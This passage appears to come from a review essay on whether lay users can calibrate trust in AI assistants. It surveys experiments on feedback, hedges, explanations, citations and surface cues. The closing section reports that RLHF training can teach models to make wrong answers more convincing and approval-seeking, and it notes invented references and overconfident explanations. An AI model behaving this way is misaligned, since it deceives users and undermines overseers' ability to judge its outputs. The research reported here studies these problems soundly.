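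An assistant can earn a track record in the same way when it suggests fixes for a jammed printer or a broken spreadsheet. It cannot easily do so with credence goods, because the user never becomes able to check them. A record can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model, and a record built on spreadsheets may be a poor guide to the assistant's answers about tenancy law. The next section covers experiments on how well people learn from the records they do have.

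### The sceptical argument

These difficulties can be combined into an argument that lay users cannot calibrate their trust at all:

1. To calibrate her trust, a user needs evidence that is correlated with correctness.
2. A lay user cannot get such evidence from the content of an answer.
3. Other evidence is either missing or uninformative.
4. Therefore a lay user cannot calibrate her trust.

The argument is valid, and each premise has something going for it. Each is also open to a serious objection.

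A user can be calibrated without evidence that correlates with correctness, which is needed only for discrimination. User A in the worked example was perfectly calibrated just by knowing the assistant's overall accuracy. But she must have learned this figure somewhere, and it has to fit her kind of question. If the assistant is right about tenancy law only 64% of the time, a tenant who relies on the overall figure of 80% is overconfident by 16 points. So a user still needs information about accuracy from outside the answer.

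Most lay users know something relevant to their question, although the claim about content treats them as knowing nothing. The woman knows her own medical history. If she once had a stomach ulcer and the answer about ibuprofen does not mention ulcers, she has a reason to doubt it without consulting a pharmacist. On Lange's account of when to defer to AI, users should withhold or reconsider their deference when they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. Any careful reader can also spot a sum that does not add up, or a notice period given as 30 days in one paragraph and two months in another.

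Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and such contradictions appear in 30% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. Finding a contradiction divides the odds that an answer is right by ten, from 4 to 1 to 0.4 to 1, so the chance that it is right falls from 80% to about 29%. This check helps separate right answers from wrong ones and requires no expertise. Finding no contradiction raises the chance only to about 85%, because 14 of the 20 wrong answers don't contain one.

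Hardwig would add that a layman can raise an objection, but only an expert can say whether it is a good one. A lay user might object that an answer gives two different notice periods, for example, when perhaps they apply to different kinds of tenancy. This is presumably why a few right answers would also seem contradictory. So the premise is false as stated, but the weaker claim that most wrong answers look fine to a lay user may well be true.

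Someone who can't judge an answer directly can still find some other evidence. She can check a sudoku solution, run a script on copies of her files, or read the tests of assistants that researchers publish in many fields. If she wants to know how often an assistant is right about common drug interactions, other people can answer that for her. This is easier than deciding which of several disagreeing experts to believe, where the evidence often points both ways. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, addresses that harder problem and doubts that assessing the rival experts will reliably leave a novice with a better-justified judgment.

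So the argument fails as a general claim about lay users, although it still applies to some of their questions. Suppose a tenant asks whether an unusual clause is enforceable in a small jurisdiction. The answer reads well and fits everything she knows. Nobody has tested the assistant on that jurisdiction's law, and unless there is a dispute she will never learn whether the answer was right. She has no good initial estimate of how likely it is to be right, and no way to improve that estimate. She can still compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of a lawyer, but without knowing how likely a mistake is.

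## Learning from experience how far to trust an assistant

The woman with the three questions has now used the same assistant for months, but she has rarely found out whether its answers were right. She could see that the script worked, whereas the advice about her deposit and the ibuprofen could have been wrong without her noticing. The sceptical argument that lay users cannot calibrate their trust is hardest to answer when feedback is this poor. So it matters how much people learn from feedback, and whether they can learn anything without it.

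### Five conversations with an advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people's reliance on an advisor changes as its record builds up. Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students got about half of them right, no better than guessing.

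Participants then discussed five of their questions with an advisor, one at a time, for up to five minutes each, and answered each question again afterwards. The advisor was usually a language model, told to argue as persuasively as it could for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assigned answer was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The advisor agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, so the share of participants who switched to its answer shows how far they still relied on it.

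The table gives that share for each group. Where there was feedback, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation.

| Experiment and advisor | People deciding | Feedback | Advisor right four times before | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
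| 3, GPT-4.5 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | 140 adults online | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | 123 adults online | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The overall rates differ between experiments partly because the final questions were different. In Experiments 1 and 2, the final question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. Experiment 4 used questions that participants had answered confidently, half of them correctly and half incorrectly.

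When people received feedback, they relied much more on an advisor that had been right than on one that had been wrong, but without feedback the advisor's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 is in the wrong direction, but it could easily be due to chance. The researchers randomly assigned students in that experiment to feedback or no feedback, so the contrast does not come from comparing different kinds of students.

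The students who make up the 67% in Experiment 3 all gave up a right answer for a wrong one, but they were behaving sensibly. Across the experiments, answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. Suppose a student initially thought every level of advisor accuracy equally likely. After seeing the advisor get four out of four right, she should put the chance that it is right next time at 5 in 6. If it then contradicts an answer of hers that has a 55% chance of being right, the odds are about 4 to 1 in the advisor's favour. She should switch, and switching makes her wrong only because the researchers chose a question on which the advisor would be wrong.

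By the same reasoning, she should almost never switch to the advisor's answer after seeing it make four errors out of four. When there are only two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because she can pick the other answer. Yet 61% of students in Experiment 1 adopted the answer of an advisor they had just seen fail four times. So people learned something from feedback, but considerably less than they could have.

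### Reliance before there is any record

People relied heavily on the AI advisor from the start. In Experiment 4, when the advisor disagreed with them in their first conversation, 83% switched to the AI's answer, compared with 50% for a human advisor. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. This may be slightly too strong, because the advisor was right in most of the conversations behind the 83% but in only half of the final ones. In a fairer comparison, a good record raised switching from 74% to 90%, though the evidence for this increase is borderline.

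Switching reflects how good the advisor's argument was as well as how much people trusted the advisor. Another 217 students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message giving an AI assistant's answer, with no argument. Among those who received feedback, about 30% switched the first time they disagreed with it. A fluent argument may therefore explain much of what looks like high initial trust.

The comparison with human advisors is weak evidence about assistants and professionals, because the advisors were other participants who had taken the same quiz. They had to argue against their own answer 48% of the time, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A good record did little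 to make these advisors more persuasive, perhaps because their explanations undermined it. A pharmacist with a good record would presumably be more persuasive.

### Noticing errors without learning from them

Students who got no feedback could sometimes tell when the advisor was wrong. When it disagreed with them during the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. There was no gap with the one-line messages, so something in the conversations must have helped students tell the difference.

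This ability depended on how sure people were of their own answers. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI advisor's true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90% confident, but only about 1 point among those who had been 50% confident. People usually consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, so this ability would often give them little protection.

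Students resisted some false claims but did not become more sceptical of the advisor that made them. In Experiment 2, they rated the always-wrong advisor as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet relied on it just as much in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. This is weak evidence of trust resilience, because nobody had told the students that the advisor was wrong.

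Ordinary assistants differ from these advisors in ways that probably matter. Their mistakes are usually accidental, whereas the advisors were allowed to invent facts and defended their assigned answers to the end in nearly all conversations. An assistant that is wrong every time would also be very unusual. Three of the four experiments used students at one American university, nobody earned money for a right answer, and all five conversations took place in a single session. People with more at stake might look harder for signs of error, but that only helps if there are signs to find, and the two-option format removed several that an ordinary user might have.

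### What agreement can reveal

Two older studies found that people can learn how good an advisor is without feedback. In one, as Jones and colleagues describe it, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the years of historical events and gave them advice as a year and a range. Someone who knows roughly when the US constitution was signed can see that 1778 is a good guess and 1450 a terrible one. A range of 1100 to 2020 also shows that the advisor has no idea. A choice between two options reveals much less about what the advisor knows, and a persuasive explanation may make a bad choice look reasonable.

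Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them. This helps people identify good advisors when their own answers are usually right, because a good advisor will then agree with them more often than a bad one. Jones and colleagues made agreement uninformative by choosing equal numbers of right and wrong answers and having every advisor agree with half of them. Without feedback, a student therefore saw the same pattern of agreement whether an advisor was always right or always wrong.

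A little algebra shows why this route is also of limited use to a lay user. Suppose she is right with probability *u* on questions with two options, the assistant is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = *ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)

If a user is right 70% of the time, an assistant that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 66% of questions, and one that guesses will agree on 50%. She would need about 60 questions to tell the two apart by the usual statistical standards. If she is guessing, they will agree half the time however good the assistant is. So the less she knows about a subject, the less she can learn about the assistant from whether it agrees with her.

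Real questions usually have more than two possible answers, so someone with partial knowledge can rule out some of the wrong ones. A tenant who knows that notice periods run to weeks or months would doubt an assistant that told her three years. But she could not tell whether one month or two was correct, so however many such answers she saw, she would not learn how often the assistant gets them right.

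### A chatbot that gave bad security advice

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, watched people act on an assistant's advice rather than answer quiz questions. In a laboratory, 15 people who were not security professionals set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help and no internet access. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock. The chatbot was meant to give good advice on each person's first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once.

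Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it, but trust in the chatbot doesn't fully explain why. Based mainly on participants' ratings, the researchers classed them as trusting the good version in 34 of 42 cases, but the bad version in only 11 of 28. Several people doubted the advice and followed it anyway, including one who had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but no experience of firewalls to fall back on.

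What people already knew affected which bad advice they doubted. Five of the six people given bad advice about the screen lock distrusted the advice, since most people know why an unattended computer should lock itself. Four of the six told to run several antivirus programs trusted that advice, which fits the common-sense idea that more protection is better.

The participants did get one kind of feedback, which was whether the chatbot's directions worked. If it sent them to a button that wasn't there, they noticed at once and trusted it less. When they knew little about a subject, accurate directions made them more willing to trust the rest of the advice. But Lit and colleagues had trained the bad version to give correct directions too, so correct directions were no evidence that the rest of the advice was good. In an ordinary assistant they might well be, since a model that gives the right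 location for the firewall settings may also recommend the right values for them.

The study probably overstates how readily people follow such advice at home, because participants were told to finish each task based on the chatbot's advice and could not look anything up. No group received bad advice from the start, so it is unclear whether the three tasks with good advice made people more trusting.

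### Carrying trust from one field to another

A user who has feedback on an assistant's work in one field may try to use it to judge the assistant in another field where they have none. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. They fixed the AI's accuracy separately for each task, then compared people's estimates of that accuracy with what Bayes' rule would imply.

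Within each task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Someone whose estimate should have dropped from 80% to 60%, for example, would have lowered it to about 70%. People also carried part of their estimate into the next task. Those whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next 3 to 4 points higher. This link may exist partly because some people expect a lot of AI at any task, since those more inclined to trust automation also began with higher estimates.

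Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh with each new task, because an AI's accuracy can vary so much from task to task. That seems too strict. If assistants that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning travel, experience with one task is evidence about the other. Suppose the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.35 across assistants and vary by about the same amount. Learning that an assistant is 10 points better at grammar than expected should raise a user's estimate for travel by about 3.5 points, which is roughly what people did. So whether they carried over too much from one task to the other depends on the actual correlation, which few users could know.

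Other evidence suggests that people overestimate how closely an AI's abilities are linked. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 paper, reports that people expected these abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

People also distinguish between fields in a fairly orderly way. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model answer one question changes a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. They asked people how likely a model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, medicine and logic puzzles.

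For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, is unlikely to change anyone's view of its arithmetic. To learn more from each judgment, the researchers had to look for pairs likely to change people's minds. They also trained a small language model to predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one.

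Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can do worse in practice if it leads people to misjudge what it does well. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly restrict the first to arithmetic, where it is always right. She may reasonably assume that the second can do all three, and if she uses it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

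They then tested eight models against the expectations their program predicted people would have. GPT-4 matched those expectations best of the eight when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when a wrong answer was so harmful that people should act only above 99% confidence. The gap in the high-stakes case was small (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model) and rested on 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the ranking is of historical interest, but misplaced confidence is still a risk with any assistant whose weaknesses are hard to guess from its strengths.

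### Expecting machines to find hard what people find hard

People guess what someone else can do partly from how difficult the task is. If a friend solves a hard equation, most of us would assume he can solve an easy one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason the same way about ChatGPT, using 414 school mathematics questions. The 2023 version they used got 82% of the questions right, and it did about as well on the questions people found hard as on the ones people found easy.

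Participants, however, expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that more people got wrong. For every extra 10 people in 100 who got a question wrong, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of answering correctly by about 3 points, roughly half the 6.5 points by which they lowered it for a randomly chosen person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, although for this model both failures were about equally informative.

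Experience did not fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Humans were right 78% of the time on easy questions and 23% on hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard questions. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of people ended up giving it both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral black box.

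Projecting human expectations can also make people give up on a useful assistant. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had given a useless answer. Some saw a mistake a person might have made, and others saw a bizarre one. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install one would be the humanlike mistake, and advice on the best brand of baby food would be the bizarre one. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless, but the bizarre ones lowered trust by 75% more. Fewer of the people who saw them then chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles (39% against 49%). Most of this chatbot's answers were very useful, so an odd mistake was less of a warning than it would have been from a person.

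Assistants have improved a great deal since then and now have much less trouble with easy written questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 written trick questions. Its makers used to state on its website that people still outperformed every model, but they have crossed that claim out.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so it probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Even so, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. A user who assumes that today's best assistants will get an easy question right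 will therefore usually be correct.

The assumption works less well for consistency. Someone who can count the mugs in a picture today can count them again tomorrow or in a slightly different picture. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four close variants and recorded how often a model was consistently right across the variants and repeated attempts. The five best models averaged 85.8%. A model's success on one easy question is therefore weaker evidence of a dependable skill than a person's would be.

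Pictures, the other weak point, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of basic visual skills, reports that the models it covered scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting, even as their overall scores rose. An assistant that can correctly describe a drug's side effects may still miscount the tablets left in a photographed strip, and such a mistake isn't much reason to doubt what it wrote about the side effects.

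Human difficulty is still sometimes a good guide to what models find difficult, even with pictures. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, people answered 87.2% of questions about relations correctly, such as which object is closer to another, but only 71.3% of questions that depended on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near something. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than people on both kinds, but it was also less accurate on the second, scoring 94.2% and 85.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only approximate. Someone who used human accuracy to predict the model's would have ranked the two kinds of question correctly but underestimated the model's accuracy on both.

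### Gell-Mann amnesia

The writer Michael Crichton described newspaper readers who see that an article about their own field is full of mistakes, then turn the page and believe an article about a field they don't know. He called this habit "Gell-Mann amnesia", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. People could easily do the same with AI assistants. A cardiologist might catch an assistant making a mistake about heart drugs, then accept its account of her tenancy agreement the same day.

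A direct test would follow experts as they used an assistant in their own field and then in another, but none of the experiments here does this. The closest evidence comes from the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments who received no feedback. They resisted many of the false claims on questions they felt sure about, then relied on the same advisor just as much later. But their confidence was often misplaced, and they may have known it. A cardiologist who sees a wrong dose is in a stronger position, because her own knowledge gives her something close to the feedback the students lacked.

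Other results suggest that the amnesia is only partial. The people Biswas and colleagues studied carried about a third of their estimate into an unrelated task. The parents who saw bizarre answers overreacted rather than forgot, although they were still judging the chatbot on parenting. People may remember glaring errors and forget merely technical ones.

Experts would have some reason to discount the errors they find in their own field when they ask an assistant about another. An assistant can be worse on heart drugs than on tenancy law, and a cardiologist probably asks harder questions about the heart than a patient would. The assistant may therefore be wrong less often on her simpler questions about her lease. To show that experts discount these errors too much, a researcher would need to know the assistant's accuracy in both fields on the questions those experts would ask. The researcher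 could then show some experts its errors in their own field and compare how much they rely on it in the other field with how much experts who had seen no errors do.

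## What people go by when they cannot judge the content

The woman with the three questions often has no record to go on, but she can see how long the answer is, how well it reads, how sure it sounds, whether it gives reasons or sources, and whether it contradicts itself. Any of these surface signs may change how much she trusts the answer. By the likelihood-ratio rule, a sign should change her trust only if it is more common or less common in right answers than in wrong ones.

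### How much the text gives away

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, but users normally don't see it. The researchers recorded this probability for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty. For trivia questions, they asked a small version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as the measure of its confidence.

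They then showed people the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people judged 40 questions each, with explanations as the models ordinarily wrote them. In the table, discrimination is the chance that people gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

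| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 75.1% | 58.9% | 69.4% |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 74.6% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o (small), calibration error | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
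| GPT-4o (small), discrimination | 78.1% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

People who read the ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better calibrated than the rest, and there was no good evidence that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

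The calibration gap is harder to interpret because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which meant including more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions but on 85% of a larger sample, so someone who correctly expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident in the model. The result for PaLM 2 is easier to interpret. It was right about half the time on both the chosen questions and the full set, and people still misjudged it by 29 points.

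In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had told the models to write as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each question appeared with all three wordings, whatever the model's actual confidence, and people were more confident when the wording sounded surer. When the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, calibration and discrimination improved for all three models.

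Nobody in the experiment used an assistant that matched its wording to its confidence, so the gain is simulated. The researchers also picked the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 20.3 points and discrimination was 64.9%, so the average gain was a little over half the gain in the table.

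Matched wording improved discrimination, but it did not make participants right more often on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. But their only alternative to the model's answer was their own guess, whereas the woman could respond to "I am not sure" by ringing a pharmacist.

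### Length, detail and fluency

The same experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the bare answers. Yet discrimination was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare answers, so the extra text made people more confident without helping them pick out the right answers.

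Length is also a poor guide to what people know. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), 100 people described pictures from fields such as basketball and classic rock, then took a quiz on each field. Those who knew more did not clearly write more words (a correlation of 0.10), but they did make more specific statements (0.45). People who scored above 90% on the quiz averaged 1.68 specific statements per description, compared with 0.55 for those below 50%.

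Another 160 people read descriptions by two writers at a time and guessed which writer had done better on the quiz. Bower and colleagues report that these readers chose correctly 65% of the time with only one description from each writer, so people can learn something about a stranger's knowledge from a few words.

Readers can tell that a description is specific without knowing the subject, but they need some knowledge to tell that it is false. One participant described a photograph as "Stephen King, the writer of *Jurassic Park*", and only a reader who knows that Michael Crichton wrote *Jurassic Park* will see the error. In this experiment the risk of being misled was small, because only about 14% of specific statements were false. Participants who didn't know a subject mostly had little specific to say about it.

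This link between detail and knowledge does not hold for assistants. An assistant can give a wrong date, dosage or section of a statute in as much detail as the right one. A habit that works reasonably well with people could therefore mislead the woman when she uses an assistant, although Bower and colleagues did not test this.

There is less direct evidence about fluency. *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than AI-sourced snippets* (2024) gave 199 people three hard general-knowledge questions, each with a suggested answer written by ChatGPT or taken from the extract Google shows above its search results. Participants gained or lost a few cents depending on whether they were right. They relied on the two kinds of answer about equally and overall reported similar trust in them.

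This is some evidence that a chatbot's prose is not unusually persuasive. But Google's extracts come from web pages written for the public, so both groups read fluent text. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter would have to compare the same answer in fluent and clumsy prose.

### Hedges

People respond strongly to an assistant's first few words. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Even similar phrases could have quite different effects, with reliance at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the smaller differences may be noise.

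*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on medical questions that most lay people could not answer. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The first of these groups saw no hedges, the second saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" on half the answers, and the third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

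| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Own answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The researchers placed these hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as any other. Accuracy probably rose because the hedges prompted people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A hedge raised their accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it only from 92% to 89% when the AI was right, since a search would usually confirm a right answer.

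Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is thin. Although only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with 79.5% to 73.4% for first-person hedges.

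The clearest difference was in how much people wanted to use the system, which averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with none. A company that judged its assistant by this measure would have a reason to remove "I'm not sure", even though people who saw that phrase made better decisions.

The group with no AI did best, but mainly because the AI was wrong half the time. With a more accurate assistant, random hedges would waste more of the user's effort, and it would matter more whether the hedged answers were the wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 questions out of 100 and hedges on 10 of its 20 wrong answers but only 8 of its 80 right ones. Then 44% of the hedged answers are right, compared with 88% of the others. The woman could catch half the errors by checking only the 18 hedged answers.

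### Explanations and contradictions

An assistant usually gives reasons for its answer, which should in principle help users see when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered half of them correctly. Its responses came with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. Participants received no feedback.

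| What Theta's response contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people more satisfied and more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. When answers had no sources, participants wanted to follow up on 71% of the right answers without an explanation, but only 28% of those with one. The figures for wrong answers were similar, so explanations discouraged further questions even when they were needed.

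Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, Theta wrongly claimed that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's people, then put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

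Contradiction is therefore the only sign here that a lay user can find in the text itself and that seems to track correctness. But most people accepted the contradictory answers, even though the explanations were only a paragraph long and needed no special knowledge. Twelve explanations of each kind are also too few to show how much a contradiction should lower a user's confidence. The wrong explanations came from asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct, and a model may contradict itself more often when it has to defend a claim that conflicts with what it has learned. The contradictions also arose by accident on three questions, so something else about those questions might explain part of the difference.

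### Citations that people do not open

Sources were the only addition in the experiment that both raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. When answers came without explanations, the increase was about 6 points and the decrease was 10. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and participants opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where they could.

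When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 20% for people without sources. Opening a source probably helped, though people who click on links may be more careful in general. Most people who opened one still gave a wrong answer. The pages were real and relevant, but readers had to find the right fact and apply it to the question.

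Links also make answers seem better justified to people who don't open them. Participants rated how well Theta justified its wrong answers at 3.90 out of 7 when the answers came with sources alone, and 2.81 when they came with nothing. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking them. Kim and colleagues warn that invented or irrelevant sources might make matters worse by adding credibility without correcting users. Users who don't open the links are unlikely to notice that the sources are bad.

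People may not realise how rarely they check. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment on hedges, participants clicked a link for 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the group, but reported basing their decision on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant treated an answer as right if the title of a link agreed with it. People also seem to check more when they are watched. When the Theta researchers had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate of opening sources was 64%.

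A more accurate assistant changes which additions help most. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered 58% of questions correctly with the answer alone, 65% with sources, 66% with an explanation and 69% with both. They would have got 80% right by accepting every answer. People who use surface signs to decide which answers to reject can do worse than people who reject none, because they reject too many correct ones.

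### What students report going by

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science. The students rated ChatGPT on seven qualities, which together accounted for 44% of the variation in their overall trust. Only their ratings of its expertise and of how well it handled ethical risks made a significant difference once the other qualities were taken into account. How human it seemed had almost no connection with trust.

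This is less reassuring than it sounds, because students who trust ChatGPT for seeming expert must somehow judge its expertise, and outside their own subject they probably use the same signs as everyone else. One language student, who knew enough about writing to judge it, remarked that ChatGPT's writing "sounds great if you skim it" but doesn't really say anything.

Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week also trusted it more, rating their trust at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for the others. Frequent use may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more. Students who felt they understood how language models work trusted it slightly less than those who didn't (3.06 against 3.35), though this difference was barely statistically significant.

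Of 11 tasks, finding references correlated most strongly with students' overall trust in ChatGPT (0.31). Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of over-reliance, because ChatGPT was known to invent references. But students trusted it least with references, averaging 2.19 out of 5, so as a group they seem to have known about the problem. The correlation may only mean that generally trusting students differ most from others on tasks where there is most room for doubt. It is also not much higher than those for problem-solving (0.24) and gathering information (0.23).

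### Training on approval

Some surface signs may be unreliable because of how developers train assistants. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second program to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant to produce answers that this program scores highly. If people cannot tell which answer is right, they will choose the one that convinces them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this could explain why assistants give overconfident explanations, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones.

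Even a reliable sign can lose its value in this way. Suppose that, before training, careful explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, so people reasonably prefer them. If the assistant then learns to write careful explanations for all its answers, the explanations no longer help people choose between answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the output within a few minutes. In three set-ups, training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

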